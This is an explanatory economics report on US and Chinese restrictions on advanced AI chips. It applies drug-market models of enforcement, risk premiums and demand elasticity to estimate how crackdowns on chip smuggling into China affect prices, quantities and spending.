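# Whether crackdowns on the supply of scarce AI inputs raise prices and push supply underground

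## The inputs AI needs and who restricts them

Export controls are government rules on which goods, software and know-how may leave a country and who may receive them. Since 2022 the United States has used them to keep the most powerful chips for artificial intelligence (AI) out of China, and since 2025 China has restricted imports of some of the same chips. Chinese firms still want the chips, and unauthorised trade meets part of the demand. Economists have studied similar trades in drugs, alcohol and tobacco, and they expect a crackdown on supply to raise prices, drive sellers into hiding and send buyers looking for other routes and substitutes.

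### Chips, rented computing power, tools and minerals

Training and running large AI models takes computing power on a scale that only specialised chips provide. Nvidia, an American company, designs the chips in greatest demand but does not manufacture them. TSMC, the world's largest contract chipmaker, makes Nvidia's H200 in Taiwan, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). A factory for such chips costs well over ten billion dollars and takes years to build, so output in any year depends on investments made several years earlier. The fast memory that sits beside the processor comes almost entirely from three manufacturers. In December 2025, Chinese firms had ordered more than two million H200s at around $27,000 each, while Nvidia had 700,000 in stock, according to Reuters' sources in The Standard's *China's customs agents told Nvidia's H200 chips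 are not permitted, sources say*. Large buyers mostly buy the chips in servers of eight.

A firm that cannot buy servers can rent them. Remote access means using chips in another company's data centre over a network, typically by renting capacity, according to the law firm WilmerHale in *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls, used to advise that its rules did not cover selling computing capacity, because the provider ships nothing to the customer. Rented capacity cannot grow faster than the supply of chips, and it also needs buildings and electricity.

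Chip factories in turn need machines that deposit, etch and measure extremely thin layers of material. A handful of American, Japanese and Dutch firms build nearly all the advanced ones, and ASML of the Netherlands is the only supplier of machines that use extreme ultraviolet light to print the finest patterns. ASML depends on mirrors and lasers from suppliers that would be hard to replace.

Minerals such as gallium, germanium and the rare earths are used in chips, optics, and the magnets and motors of machines. China refines most of the world's supply and has restricted exports of several of these minerals since 2023. Gallium is mainly a by-product of turning bauxite into alumina for aluminium, and much germanium comes from zinc smelting, so refiners elsewhere cannot simply open a mine when the price rises.

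Export controls work better on goods that few countries can make. Congress wrote in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that controls one country applies alone to widely available goods "generally are less effective" (quoted in Gerut, 2026, *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled*). The world buys nearly one trillion chips a year, and most are cheap and widely available. AI processors are a small share of these and come from very few sources, so they are easier to control, and no other seller can quickly replace the restricted supply.

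### How a price responds

Suppose the shops in a town sell 1,000 boxes of eggs a week at $4 each. Demand is the number of boxes households would buy at each possible price, supply is the number farmers would bring to town at each price, and the market price settles where the two are equal. If the price rises 10 percent, to $4.40, and households buy 2 percent fewer boxes, or 980, the price elasticity of demand is −0.2. This elasticity is the percentage change in the quantity bought when the price rises by one percent. Economists call demand inelastic when the figure lies between 0 and −1. When demand is inelastic, a higher price increases total spending, which matters a good deal for smuggling. Households in this example now spend $4,312 a week on eggs, up from $4,000, although they get fewer of them. If they had cut back to 800 boxes, an elasticity of −2, they would have spent $3,520.

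The same figure can be used to estimate how much a shortage raises prices. If disease kills enough hens to cut the egg supply by 2 percent, the price has to rise by about 10 percent before households buy that much less. Farmers can't replace the lost eggs right away because a chick takes about five months to become a laying hen. Until then, farmers whose flocks survived earn more for the same work.

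A high price alone does not show whether supply has fallen or demand has risen. Eggs get more expensive if half the town takes up baking, even if the hens lay as many as before.

### What Washington restricts

The American chip controls are mostly a licence requirement in law, though newspapers usually call them a ban. The exporter must apply to BIS, which decides under a published policy. If that policy is a "presumption of denial", the exporter can expect a refusal, so the requirement works as a ban. If BIS reviews applications case by case, it allows some sales, on conditions. Enforcement is separate from licensing and consists of the inspections, seizures, fines and prosecutions that officials use against people who ignore the rule.

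Enforcement can tighten even as the rules loosen, as happened in 2026. In January BIS relaxed its policy for one class of chips. By May, Gerut reported, Congress had given the bureau another $44 million, and the administration was asking for $450 million and 1,077 posts for fiscal 2027, which would double the export control workforce. BIS had also announced nearly $420 million in penalties and forfeitures over semiconductor technology for China within twelve months. That total is a poor measure of the risk to a chip smuggler because $252 million of it came from a single case against Applied Materials, which makes chipmaking tools.

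The main dates on the American side are these:

- 7 October 2022: BIS issues its first broad controls on advanced computing chips, on goods that contain them and on chipmaking equipment. The stated purpose, as Gerut relates, was to deny China chips that could serve military modernisation, intelligence and surveillance.
- 17 October 2023: BIS issues two more rules to reinforce those of 2022, as it describes them in BIS's *Commerce Releases Clarifications of Export Control Rules to Restrict the PRC's Access*. They kept the China-wide licence requirement and closed loopholes, according to the trade lawyers of Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*.
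- April 2025: the Commerce Department requires a licence for the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with the earlier rules. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), by a research group that tracks computing power, puts China's H20 imports up to then at almost $18 billion, or some 220,000 H100-equivalents (the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would supply the same computing power).
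- July 2025: Washington lifts the H20 restriction. Press accounts and Epoch AI speak of the three months in between as a ban.
- December 2025 and January 2026: President Trump says that Nvidia may sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers, and BIS puts this into a rule, which the Federal Register published on 15 January.
- March 2026: federal prosecutors announce the arrest of a cofounder of the server maker Supermicro over an alleged $2.5 billion scheme to divert servers to China; he has pleaded not guilty.
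- 19 November 2026: a rule on remote access takes effect, as the law firm Morrison Foerster reports in Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

The H200 is roughly six times as powerful as the H20. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* lists the conditions on its sale. Shipments to China and Macau may not exceed half of what the supplier ships to American customers for domestic use, and they may not reduce the production capacity available to those customers. Buyers must follow compliance procedures, including screening. An independent laboratory in the United States must test the chips, so those made in Taiwan pass through the United States on their way to China and incur a 25 percent tariff on entry. Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation, including the B200 and B300, remained under the controls.

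### What Beijing restricts

China has blocked AI chips that the United States allows to be exported, beginning with Nvidia's H20. From around August 2025, weeks after Washington had lifted its own restriction on the chip, China imposed what a Reuters report in The Standard calls a "de facto" block on H20 sales. Nvidia's chief executive at the time, Jensen Huang, said that the company's share of the Chinese AI chip market had shrunk to zero.

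The sequence for the H200 was similar but less clear. On 8 January 2026, *China reportedly tells tech firms to pause Nvidia H200 orders* (Nusca, 2026) relayed reports that officials had asked some companies to halt their orders. The following week, according to Reuters' sources, customs authorities told customs agents that the H200 was not permitted to enter China, and officials summoned technology companies to tell them not to buy it "unless necessary". One source described this as "basically a ban for now". Tom's Hardware's *Chinese companies reportedly considering sourcing H200 chips from the black market* stated without qualification that Beijing had banned the imports. Reuters' sources, however, did not know whether this was a formal ban or a temporary measure, and Reuters could not establish whether it covered existing orders. Chinese customs and the two ministries concerned did not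 answer its questions. Reuters' more cautious account is the better one to rely on, though it also depends on anonymous sources.

Beijing changed course before the end of the month. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent received approval to buy a combined total of more than 400,000 H200s, according to Reuters' sources in The Business Times' *China approves first batch of Nvidia H200 chip imports*. Few of those chips seem to have arrived. In May, Tom's Hardware's *China banned Nvidia 5090D V2 while CEO Jensen Huang was in town* still described Beijing as refusing the H200. It also cited a *Financial Times* report that customs had added the RTX 5090D V2 to its list of banned goods on 15 May. AI developers had been using this gaming card, which complied with American rules, because they could get nothing better.

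Reports of a limited opening emerged in July. Analysts cited in Feng's *Game-changer?* (2026) thought Beijing wanted to ease the training bottleneck temporarily while still pursuing self-sufficiency. By August, ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 H200s, according to the Reuters report in Deccan Chronicle, *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026). James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, adds that most of each company's US allowance, which he understood to be up to 100,000 chips, had to stay outside the mainland.

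CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* cites two people who told Reuters that about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong by November. At $27,000 apiece they would be worth about $16 billion, but Nvidia reported only $2.4 billion of licensed sales to China for the quarter that ended on 25 October, enough for about 89,000 chips at that price. Either the sources overstated the stockpile, or most of it dates from earlier quarters or reached Hong Kong in some other way. On 17 November Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company was no longer shipping these products to China, but gave no reason.

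Buyers face limits from both Washington and Beijing, and which is stricter depends on the chip. Washington had approved ten Chinese companies to buy the H200. If each had an allowance of 100,000, they could buy as many as a million chips, but the total Beijing was ready to admit could be fewer than 200,000, according to a July report that CNA cites. The Chinese limit was therefore probably the stricter one for the H200. For Blackwell chips, the American ban comes first. A higher H200 price in China may therefore result more from Chinese customs controls than from American prosecutions.

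Beijing's measures also push chip prices inside China both up and down, since turning chips back at the border reduces supply and telling companies not to buy reduces demand. In January 2026 the effect on supply seems to have been stronger. Resellers were asking about $330,000 for a server with eight H200s, 50% more than the list price for China, according to a *South China Morning Post* report relayed by Tom's Hardware. This is a single report of asking prices, but the timing fits, because Washington had just loosened its rule for this chip. Epoch AI notes that selling export-controlled chips is not illegal in China once they are there, so the trade is better described as a grey market than a black one.

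### Three outcomes, not one

The textbook prediction runs together a higher price, a hidden trade and a smaller quantity. Each can occur without the other two.

The tariff on licensed H200s can raise the price for a Chinese buyer even without smuggling, and a buyer whose demand is inelastic enough will order almost as many chips as before. Growing demand also raises the price, even while deliveries increase. Goods sold underground need not be expensive. Smuggled cigarettes commonly sell for less than taxed ones, and a dealer in diverted chips who runs little risk of being caught has little reason to charge much more than the ordinary price, unless chips are scarce anyway. Sales can also fall without a crackdown on sellers. According to Huang, lawful sales of the H20 disappeared after Beijing turned against them, and when a government persuades buyers to stay away, the drop in demand does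 not raise the price.

Epoch AI estimates that smuggling into China increased from 2024 to 2025, and attributes part of the increase to tighter American controls, which gave buyers more reason to go to smugglers. When smuggling grows, total supply may also grow, or it may shrink if smuggling replaces only some of the lawful sales that the controls stopped.

Quotes in China for a server with eight B300 chips, the best-documented price in this market, rose more than fivefold between late 2025 and December 2026. American enforcement became tougher in those months, but Chinese firms also wanted more computing power, and Beijing was holding back the H200, the nearest lawful alternative. The price alone therefore doesn't show how much of the rise enforcement caused, or whether fewer chips reached China as a result.

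## How the risk of being caught is added to the price

A smuggler who expects to lose some shipments, and perhaps to go to prison, stays in business only if buyers pay enough to cover those risks. Peter Reuter and Mark Kleiman made this argument about marijuana and cocaine in their 1986 essay "Risks and Prices". Caulkins and Reuter revisited it in *How Drug Enforcement Affects Drug Prices* (2010) and still thought it was right for the long run, but incomplete.

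If the police consistently seize a third of all drugs, traffickers ship 1.5 kilograms for every kilogram that reaches a user, and the price has to cover the half kilogram they lose. Dealers also want payment for danger, much as deep-sea divers earn more than construction workers with comparable jobs on land. When Caulkins and Reuter wrote, a courier company would carry a kilogram of lawful goods from Bogotá to Miami for under $50. A kilogram of cocaine cost less than $1,500 at export and around $15,000 once it had landed in Miami, and they attributed nearly all of the difference to prohibition. They estimated that in 1990, compensation for the risk of prison made up 24 percent of the American retail price of cocaine, seizures of drugs and other assets made up 8 to 11 percent, and the wholesale price in Colombia made up 1 percent.

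Working in secret is expensive in itself. Dealers dilute and pack drugs by hand because a machine that would do the job far more cheaply is too risky to keep. Kleiman (1991) points out in *Modelling Drug Markets* that dealers also cannot advertise, borrow from a bank or sign a contract that a court will enforce.

Dave (2005) calls drug enforcement a "non-monetary tax" because it raises the price much as a sales tax would. The government receives the money from an ordinary tax, and the 25 percent tariff on licensed H200s, for example, goes to the US Treasury. If a smuggler spends the same amount on front companies, detours and replacements for seized servers, the Chinese buyer pays the same extra amount, but the US government gets only fines and confiscated hardware.

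### The price at which smugglers break even

Becker, Murphy and Grossman (2006) turned this account into a formula in *The Market for Illegal Goods*. They assume many competing suppliers who can deliver as much as buyers want at the same constant cost per unit. Let c be the cost of a unit in a lawful market. A is the avoidance cost, which is the supplier's cost per unit of escaping detection, including the inefficiency of operating in secret. The chance that the authorities catch a given unit is p. When they catch one, they confiscate it and impose a further punishment worth F, which includes fines and the money value the supplier puts on a prison term.

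A supplier who ships one unit spends c + A for certain and expects to pay pF in punishment. Only a share 1 − p of the units arrives, so only that share earns the price P. Competition drives the price down until expected revenue just covers expected cost:

P(1 − p) = c + A + pF

Dividing both sides by 1 − p gives the price:

P = (c + A + pF) / (1 − p)

Take a server with a lawful cost of $550,000, an avoidance cost of $100,000 and a punishment worth $400,000. These figures are illustrations, not estimates. If the authorities catch one server in five, the supplier's expected outlay is $730,000 per server shipped, and dividing by 0.8 gives a price of $912,500. If they catch one in two, the outlay is $850,000 and the price is $1.7 million. The price of a delivered server then breaks down like this:

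| Part of the price | 20 percent caught | 50 percent caught |
|---|---|---|
| Lawful cost | $550,000 | $550,000 |
| Avoidance cost | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Replacing seized servers | $162,500 | $650,000 |
| Expected punishment | $100,000 | $400,000 |
| Price | $912,500 | $1,700,000 |

Seizures and punishment together make up the risk premium, the part of the price that compensates suppliers for their expected losses if the authorities catch them. Here the premium quadruples, from $262,500 to $1.05 million, although the chance of capture rises only two and a half times, from 20 to 50 percent. This is because the price depends on how many servers the supplier loses for each one delivered, which rises from one for every four to one for every one.

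Confiscation is already a heavy penalty for a good this expensive, so doubling the chance of capture raises the price more than doubling the punishment does. If the chance of capture stays at 20 percent, doubling the punishment to $800,000 raises the price to $1,012,500. If the punishment stays at $400,000, doubling the chance of capture to 40 percent raises the price to $1.35 million.

The punishment per server also depends on how many servers a dealer handles. Caulkins and Reuter compare a street seller who handles half a kilogram of cocaine a year with a smuggler who handles 500 kilograms. Even if the smuggler wants a hundred times as much for the risk of prison, that compensation adds only a tenth as much to the price of each gram. Suppose a chip dealer would want $4 million to accept a prison term, and officials who catch a consignment seize all of it. The punishment is $400,000 per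 server in a consignment of ten but $10,000 per server in a consignment of 400. For the larger consignment, the price at a 20 percent chance of capture would be $815,000, and nearly all of the risk premium would pay for seized hardware.

Cocaine can sell for a hundred times its price in Colombia because it costs so little to produce. A server is expensive to begin with, so such multiples are much harder to reach. With the figures above, the price reaches five times the lawful cost, or $2.75 million, only if the authorities catch two servers in three. If they caught one in five, the punishment would have to be equivalent to $7.75 million per server for the price to rise that high.

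### How smugglers respond

Harsher punishment can also lead suppliers to spend more on secrecy. Suppose that spending another $30,000 per server on a longer route or better false paperwork would reduce the chance of capture from 20 to 18 percent. If the punishment is equivalent to losing $400,000, this precaution raises the break-even price from $912,500 to about $917,000, so suppliers are better off without it. If the punishment is doubled to $800,000, the precaution lowers the break-even price from $1,012,500 to about $1,005,000, and suppliers who take it can undercut those who don't.

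Becker and colleagues show that this holds generally for punishment. The more a supplier stands to lose, the more any reduction in risk is worth, so avoidance spending rises with F. For more intensive enforcement, they allow avoidance spending to change but do not show whether it rises or falls. It rises if the crackdown multiplies the number of servers lost per server delivered by the same factor for careful and careless suppliers. If that factor is four in the example, the chance of capture becomes 50 percent without the precaution and about 47 percent with it. Careful suppliers can then sell at about $1.63 million, compared with $1.7 million for careless ones, so the precaution is now worth taking even with the punishment at $400,000. Spending could fall if the new enforcement made the precaution useless. For example, false paperwork would help little once inspectors started visiting data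 centres to count the servers.

A crackdown can therefore push a trade further underground because secrecy has become the cheaper way to deliver. Better concealment also limits the rise in price. The $1.7 million in the table is probably somewhat too high because it assumes that avoidance spending stays at $100,000.

Tougher enforcement makes successful smugglers richer, even though suppliers as a group expect no more profit than before. At a 20 percent chance of capture, a supplier who spends $650,000 on a server and gets it through sells it for $912,500, a gain of $262,500. A supplier who is caught loses the $650,000 and bears a punishment equivalent to another $400,000, for a total loss of $1.05 million. Four suppliers succeed for each one caught, so their gains offset the loss. At 50 percent, the successful supplier gains $1.05 million and the unsuccessful one loses the same amount. A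 few rich smugglers are therefore poor evidence of weak enforcement, unless one also knows how many others lost their goods or went to prison.

### From one reseller to the next

A diverted server is one that somebody bought lawfully and then passed to a buyer who is not allowed to have it. It can change hands several times before it reaches that buyer, and a crackdown may raise costs at only one of those stages. How much more the final buyer pays depends on whether the later resellers add a fixed sum or a percentage to what they paid.

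Caulkins and Reuter illustrate the difference with heroin that sells for $50,000 a kilogram on arrival in Texas and the equivalent of $500,000 in small doses in Chicago. Suppose that stricter border controls raise the first price to $75,000. If later dealers add a fixed sum to cover costs that depend on the quantity they handle, the retail price rises by about $25,000, or 5 percent, and slightly more in practice because dealers lose some of what they buy. If they add a fixed percentage, the retail price rises by 50 percent, to $750,000. A percentage makes sense when a dealer's main costs, such as theft by employees, increase with the value of the drugs. In that case, as Kleiman noted, enforcement against importers would raise retail prices more than earlier analyses had assumed.

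The evidence is divided. In the 1980s and early 1990s, American cocaine prices at the kilogram and retail levels moved roughly in proportion, which fits the percentage rule. But prices were falling at every level, and something else, such as the industry's growth, may have pushed them all down. In *The Relationship Between Illegal Drug Prices at the Retail User and Seller*, Desimone (2006) tested both rules on marijuana and cocaine prices in American cities from 1985 to 2000. The results strongly supported the fixed sum, though only for the last step, between the retail seller and the user. Caulkins and Reuter regard the question as open and mention a conjecture that percentages apply where the price per unit is very high and fixed sums elsewhere.

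For heroin, the results of the two rules differ tenfold because the import price is only a tenth of the retail price. The gap is much smaller for a server because the lawful cost is 60 percent of the final price in the example with 20 percent caught. If that cost rises by 10 percent, or $55,000, the final price rises by 6 percent under the fixed-sum rule and by 10 percent under the percentage rule. Under the formula of Becker and colleagues, it rises by $68,750, or about 7.5 percent, because replacements for seized servers also become more expensive, while secrecy and punishment cost the same as before.

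A longer chain of resellers widens the gap between fixed and percentage markups. Suppose a crackdown adds $200,000 at the first stage and the server then passes through three more resellers. If each adds a fixed sum, the final buyer pays $200,000 more. If each adds 15 percent, the final buyer pays about $304,000 more. Percentage markups seem more likely for servers, because a reseller mostly risks losing the server itself to theft, fraud or seizure, and has a lot of money tied up in it until the sale. This is a guess based on how the costs arise, and the studies behind it are all about drugs.

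### Where the model breaks

The break-even formula assumes that suppliers know the risks, that newcomers can enter freely and that unit costs stay the same however much suppliers deliver. Experience with drugs gives some reason to be cautious about the formula. Caulkins and Reuter think it plausible that American cocaine sellers faced more than five times the risk of prison in 2005 that they did in 1985, yet the price, adjusted for purity and inflation, fell to a quarter of its 1985 level.

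Pollack and Reuter (2014) write in *Does tougher enforcement make drugs more expensive?* that prohibition itself raises prices far above those of a legal market, but they found little evidence that raising the risk of arrest, prison or seizure raises them further. The studies they reviewed are few and have serious problems, so they don't show that the effect is zero. Caulkins and Reuter cite an estimate by Kuziemko and Levitt that cocaine prices would have fallen even further without tougher enforcement. Caulkins, Reuter and Taylor (2006) offer another explanation in *Can Supply Restrictions Lower Price?*. In their model, removing violent dealers can lower the price because part of what buyers pay compensates dealers for the danger they pose to each other.

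Suppliers may also misjudge their risks. People are bad at estimating probabilities and give too little weight to penalties that are years away. Dealers may take a long time to notice that sentences have become harsher, and until then they keep selling at the old price. The risk on each kilogram can even fall while enforcement budgets grow. If sales increase tenfold and enforcement fivefold, that risk halves.

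Newcomers also face some barriers to entry. According to Caulkins and Reuter, high-level smuggling takes few special skills, but people mostly learn it by working with someone already in the business. When demand grows faster than the number of capable smugglers, an arrest removes capacity that others can't replace at once. A small group of sellers may also have some control over the price. *Violence in Illicit Markets* (Prieger and Kulick, 2014), which was funded by a contractor of the tobacco company Altria, compared simple models with different degrees of competition. Depending on the model, tougher enforcement against suppliers raised their total revenue, lowered it or left it unchanged.

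Constant unit costs are the most doubtful assumption for chips, because they imply that smugglers could deliver twice as many servers next month at the same cost per server. Whether they can greatly affects how to interpret a high price. On a graph with the number of servers along the bottom and the price up the side, the demand curve slopes down from left to right, and constant unit costs make supply a horizontal line at the break-even price. A crackdown raises that line, so the price rises by the full increase in cost and buyers take fewer servers. If demand grows instead, the demand curve moves to the right, and buyers get more servers at the same price.

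Now suppose that smugglers can obtain only a fixed number of servers over the next few months, whatever buyers offer. Supply is then a vertical line, and the price settles where demand crosses it. Sellers' costs, including the risk premium, lie below that price. The gap is a scarcity rent, which sellers earn only because supply cannot expand quickly. If demand grows, the price rises but no extra servers arrive. Harsher punishment raises sellers' costs and reduces their rent, but it doesn't change the price as long as the trade stays profitable.

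More seizures do raise the price, because they remove servers from the market and move the vertical supply line to the left. Say smugglers ship 1,000 servers, the authorities catch 200, and buyers bid $1.7 million each for the other 800. The break-even price is $912,500, so the scarcity rent is $787,500 per server. If the authorities catch 280 instead, deliveries fall by 10 percent. At a price elasticity of demand of −0.5, the price rises by about 20 percent, to $2.04 million. The break-even price rises only to about $1.06 million, so the rent on each delivered server grows to about $980,000. Smugglers whose goods get through earn more than before, and this time no loss to the group offsets their gain.

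Between these two cases, supply expands somewhat when the price rises, and buyers and sellers share any added cost. If supply and demand respond equally strongly to price, each side bears half the added cost. Becker and colleagues show that a given increase in suppliers' costs raises the price less when supply is less elastic. The price also has to cover the costs of the least efficient smuggler whom buyers still need, so a smuggler with better connections earns a rent even in a settled market.

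A price of $1.7 million could mean that the authorities are seizing half of all servers and suppliers are only breaking even, or that the authorities are seizing a fifth and sellers are earning a rent of nearly $800,000. In the second case, the rent should attract new smugglers, and the price should fall as they bring in more servers.

A scarcity rent can take a while to disappear. In the American cocaine shortage of 1989–90, prices rose by 50 to 100 percent at the peak and stayed high for about 18 months. The price of heroin in Australia tripled between 2000 and 2001, for reasons that researchers still dispute, and in 2003 it was still twice its earlier level. Drug producers can respond to a high price by making more, but chip smugglers cannot make chips and have to obtain servers that would otherwise have gone to lawful customers. How long a scarcity rent on chips lasts depends largely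 on how easily smugglers can do that.

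## How buyers' response to price decides where the money goes

When a crackdown makes smuggled servers more expensive, people buy fewer of them. Whether they also spend less in total depends on the price elasticity of demand, written e below. Becker and colleagues derive this link.

Spending is price times quantity, so for a small change, the percentage change in spending is roughly the percentage change in price plus the percentage change in quantity. By the definition of elasticity, the change in quantity is e times the change in price. If suppliers compete and their unit costs are constant, the price rises by the same percentage as their costs. Therefore:

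change in spending = (1 + e) × change in cost

Both changes are in percent. Suppose enforcement raises the cost of a delivered server by 10 percent. If e is −0.5, buyers take 5 percent fewer servers and spend roughly 5 percent more. If e is −1.5, they take 15 percent fewer and spend roughly 5 percent less.

Competing suppliers expect no profit, so everything buyers spend pays for hardware, secrecy, labour and the risk of punishment. If demand is inelastic, a crackdown draws more money and labour into the trade even as fewer goods arrive, which Becker and colleagues call paradoxical.

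The illustrative server from the break-even formula cost $912,500 when the authorities caught one in five and $1.7 million when they caught one in two. Suppose smugglers deliver 1,000 servers at the lower price and e is −0.5 throughout. The trade then changes like this:

| | 20 percent caught | 50 percent caught |
|---|---|---|
| Servers smugglers buy | 1,250 | 1,465 |
| Servers delivered | 1,000 | 733 |
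| Hardware | $687.5 million | $805.9 million |
| Secrecy | $125.0 million | $146.5 million |
| Expected punishment | $100.0 million | $293.1 million |
| Buyers' total spending | $912.5 million | $1,245.5 million |

Chinese buyers receive 27 percent fewer servers, but smugglers buy 17 percent more from the lawful market to replace the ones they lose, so the manufacturer sells more. If e is −1.5, smugglers buy 787 servers, deliver only 393, and take in $668.5 million.

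Chicago Booth, the business school where Becker and Murphy taught, compares enforcement with a tax in an American drug market worth $60 billion a year. If enforcement accounts for $45 billion of suppliers' costs, a tax that produced the same price would raise that $45 billion as revenue, leaving $15 billion of real costs.

If supply is slow to expand, part of the extra spending is scarcity rent and does not pay for more labour or hardware. The formula also holds for a single seller who controls the whole market, if the elasticity is constant. But such a seller would keep raising the price as long as demand was inelastic, because a higher price would bring in more money from fewer sales. So if demand for smuggled servers is inelastic at current prices, no single seller controls the trade.

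### A fivefold rise

The formula works only for small changes. A price that rises 5.5-fold has risen by 450 percent, and multiplying that by −0.5 would mean that buyers take 225 percent fewer servers, which is impossible. For large changes, economists often assume that the elasticity stays the same at every price. The quantity is then multiplied by the price ratio raised to the power e, and spending by the same ratio raised to the power 1 + e. With a price ratio of 5.5, the results are:

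| Elasticity | Quantity left | Spending compared with before |
|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 71 percent | 3.9 times |
| −0.5 | 43 percent | 2.3 times |
| −1 | 18 percent | unchanged |
| −1.5 | 8 percent | 43 percent |

The same rise in price could therefore mean that smugglers' revenue has nearly quadrupled or fallen by more than half. The price alone is not enough to tell which row applies, and nobody publishes the number of servers sold.

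The table also assumes that buyers would want as many servers as before at the old price. In China they almost certainly wanted more. Outside trackers put the country's use of tokens, the small pieces of text that language models read and write, at about 30 trillion a day in mid-2025 and nearly 180 trillion by February 2026, according to *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026-2030* (2026). Usage at three Chinese developers grew as much as six- or sevenfold between December and February or March, according to Morgan Stanley figures in The Standard's *Prices of Nvidia's B300 server at US$1 million in China*. Demand for chips probably grew less, since better software gets more tokens out of each chip. But even if it only tripled, an elasticity of −0.5 would leave deliveries 28 percent higher than before at 5.5 times the price.

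Computing power also became more expensive outside China. The research firm SemiAnalysis reports in *The Great GPU Shortage* that the rent for an H100 on a one-year contract rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, or almost 40 percent. A crackdown on smuggling into China can hardly explain this increase.

Elasticity figures are easy to misread when demand has suddenly risen. When miners of a cryptocurrency called Pearl began renting cheap graphics cards on the marketplace vast.ai, the share of those cards in use rose from about 57 to 94 percent and the median price rose 38 percent. *The Usefulness Gap in Proof-of-Useful-Work* (2026) describes this as "near-unit elasticity". But because the miners had increased demand, the figures reflect the elasticity of supply, which is how owners responded to a higher price. Measuring how renters respond would require a change in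 supply while renters' willingness to pay stayed the same.

### What demand for chips depends on

Nobody wants a server for its own sake. Firms buy servers to train models or sell their output, so demand for servers derives from demand for AI services. Alfred Marshall set out the rules for derived demand in 1890, and economists later put them into a formula. It assumes competition, constant returns to scale and other inputs available at constant prices:

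e = −[(1 − s)σ + sη]

Here s is servers' share of the cost of the service. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how readily firms replace servers with other inputs when servers become relatively expensive. The price elasticity of demand for the service is η, written as a positive number.

Suppose, for illustration, that servers make up 60 percent of the cost, σ is 0.2 because little else can do their work, and η is 1.2. The elasticity of demand for servers is then −0.8. This elasticity changes as the price rises, which the constant-elasticity table leaves out. If the price of a server rises 5.5-fold and σ stays at 0.2, servers come to make up about 85 percent of the cost and the elasticity moves to about −1.05, so demand goes from inelastic to slightly elastic.

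The cost share also explains why buyers respond differently to price. *Efficiency vs Demand in AI Electricity* (2026), which models future energy use, assumes a price elasticity between −0.2 and −0.7 for AI computing, partly because electricity and computing cost little compared with the value of AI services. That range is plausible for a law firm whose lawyers use a chatbot, since their salaries far exceed the bill for tokens, but less plausible for the company that has to buy the servers.

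### Estimates from the sale of tokens

There seems to be no published estimate of the elasticity for the chips themselves. The best related evidence is for tokens. In *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) used data from OpenRouter, a marketplace that sells software developers access to hundreds of language models. Several companies often host the same open-source model at different prices, so researchers can compare their sales while holding the model's quality constant.

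Across 32,539 daily observations, a comparison that ignored differences between models gave an elasticity of −0.55. This understates the response to price because better models both cost more and attract more use. Accounting for differences between models gave −1.08. The researchers' preferred estimate, −1.11, also accounted for lasting differences between hosts and daily changes in each model's popularity. Its standard error is 0.22, so the true value could plausibly lie between about −0.7 and −1.5.

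These elasticities are for one host's sales of one model. If that host raises its price, customers can buy the identical model elsewhere, and OpenRouter's software may switch them automatically. Switching doesn't help them when every host raises its price at once, so Demirer and colleagues think the elasticity for the whole market is substantially smaller, at least in the short run. A crackdown on smuggling raises prices at every stall in Shenzhen, so −1.11 is better treated as a rough upper limit on how strongly token buyers respond in the short run than as an estimate for chips.

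*State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens sold through OpenRouter, gives a far lower figure. Models that cost 10 percent less had only 0.5 to 0.7 percent more usage, which would mean an elasticity of about −0.06. But this compares models of different quality, so it has the same bias as the −0.55 above. The study is more useful for its contrast between companies that pay high prices for critical tasks and hobbyists who choose cheap models.

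*The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) reports that the prices Demirer and colleagues collected are list prices, which can differ from what customers pay. It also reports that only 35.8 percent of applications on OpenRouter used two or more models in the latest month, so most customers do not readily switch to another model.

Other economists expect demand to be elastic because cheaper computing makes new uses worthwhile. *The Economics of Proof-of-Useful-Work* (2026) assumes this. *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* (2026) reports an elasticity of 1.42 in size, but the figure comes from a simulation that halved token prices, so it reflects the model's design. The trading firm Citadel Securities offers some market evidence in *Global Macro Strategy Elastic Expectations*, which shows rents for H100 chips recovering by August 2026 while token prices fell. The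 firm reads this as tentative evidence that cheap tokens generate enough extra use to keep chips busy. But better models would have produced the same pattern by making customers want more tokens at any price.

Even a reliable estimate of the elasticity of demand for tokens would not apply directly to chips. Servers are only part of the cost of a token, so a 10 percent increase in their price raises the token price by less than 10 percent. This makes demand for servers less elastic than demand for tokens, as long as firms can't replace the servers with something else. Training a new model also takes computing power that isn't sold through a token marketplace. But servers last for years, so a firm that finds the price too high can run its old ones a little longer. Its purchases in a given month may therefore fall sharply even if its use of computing power hardly changes.

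### Who is buying

Developers of frontier models, the most capable at any given time, probably respond least to price. Less powerful chips can run finished models well, but training a frontier model takes thousands of B300s, according to Tom's Hardware's *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China*. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution calls Nvidia's hardware a "decisive factor" in this market. A developer that stops training for a year risks falling behind its rivals, and the money it saved on servers would not make up for that.

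American developers' experience suggests that such a firm may have little room to cut back. *Is the business of frontier AI companies selling tokens?* (Peterson, 2026) cites a Reuters report that Anthropic has infrastructure obligations of at least $518 billion over about a decade and must pay roughly 80 percent of that whether or not it uses the capacity. SemiAnalysis found that in early 2026, customers who had rented chips were unwilling to give them up even as prices rose. Contracts in China may differ, but firms there probably have much the same fear of losing capacity they cannot get back.

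Many large Chinese technology companies avoid owning Nvidia hardware for fear of American sanctions, The Standard reports, so they may not be the ones buying at the stalls. They can instead rent from a data-centre operator that takes the risk, and the operator will pay as much for a server as its tenants' rent allows.

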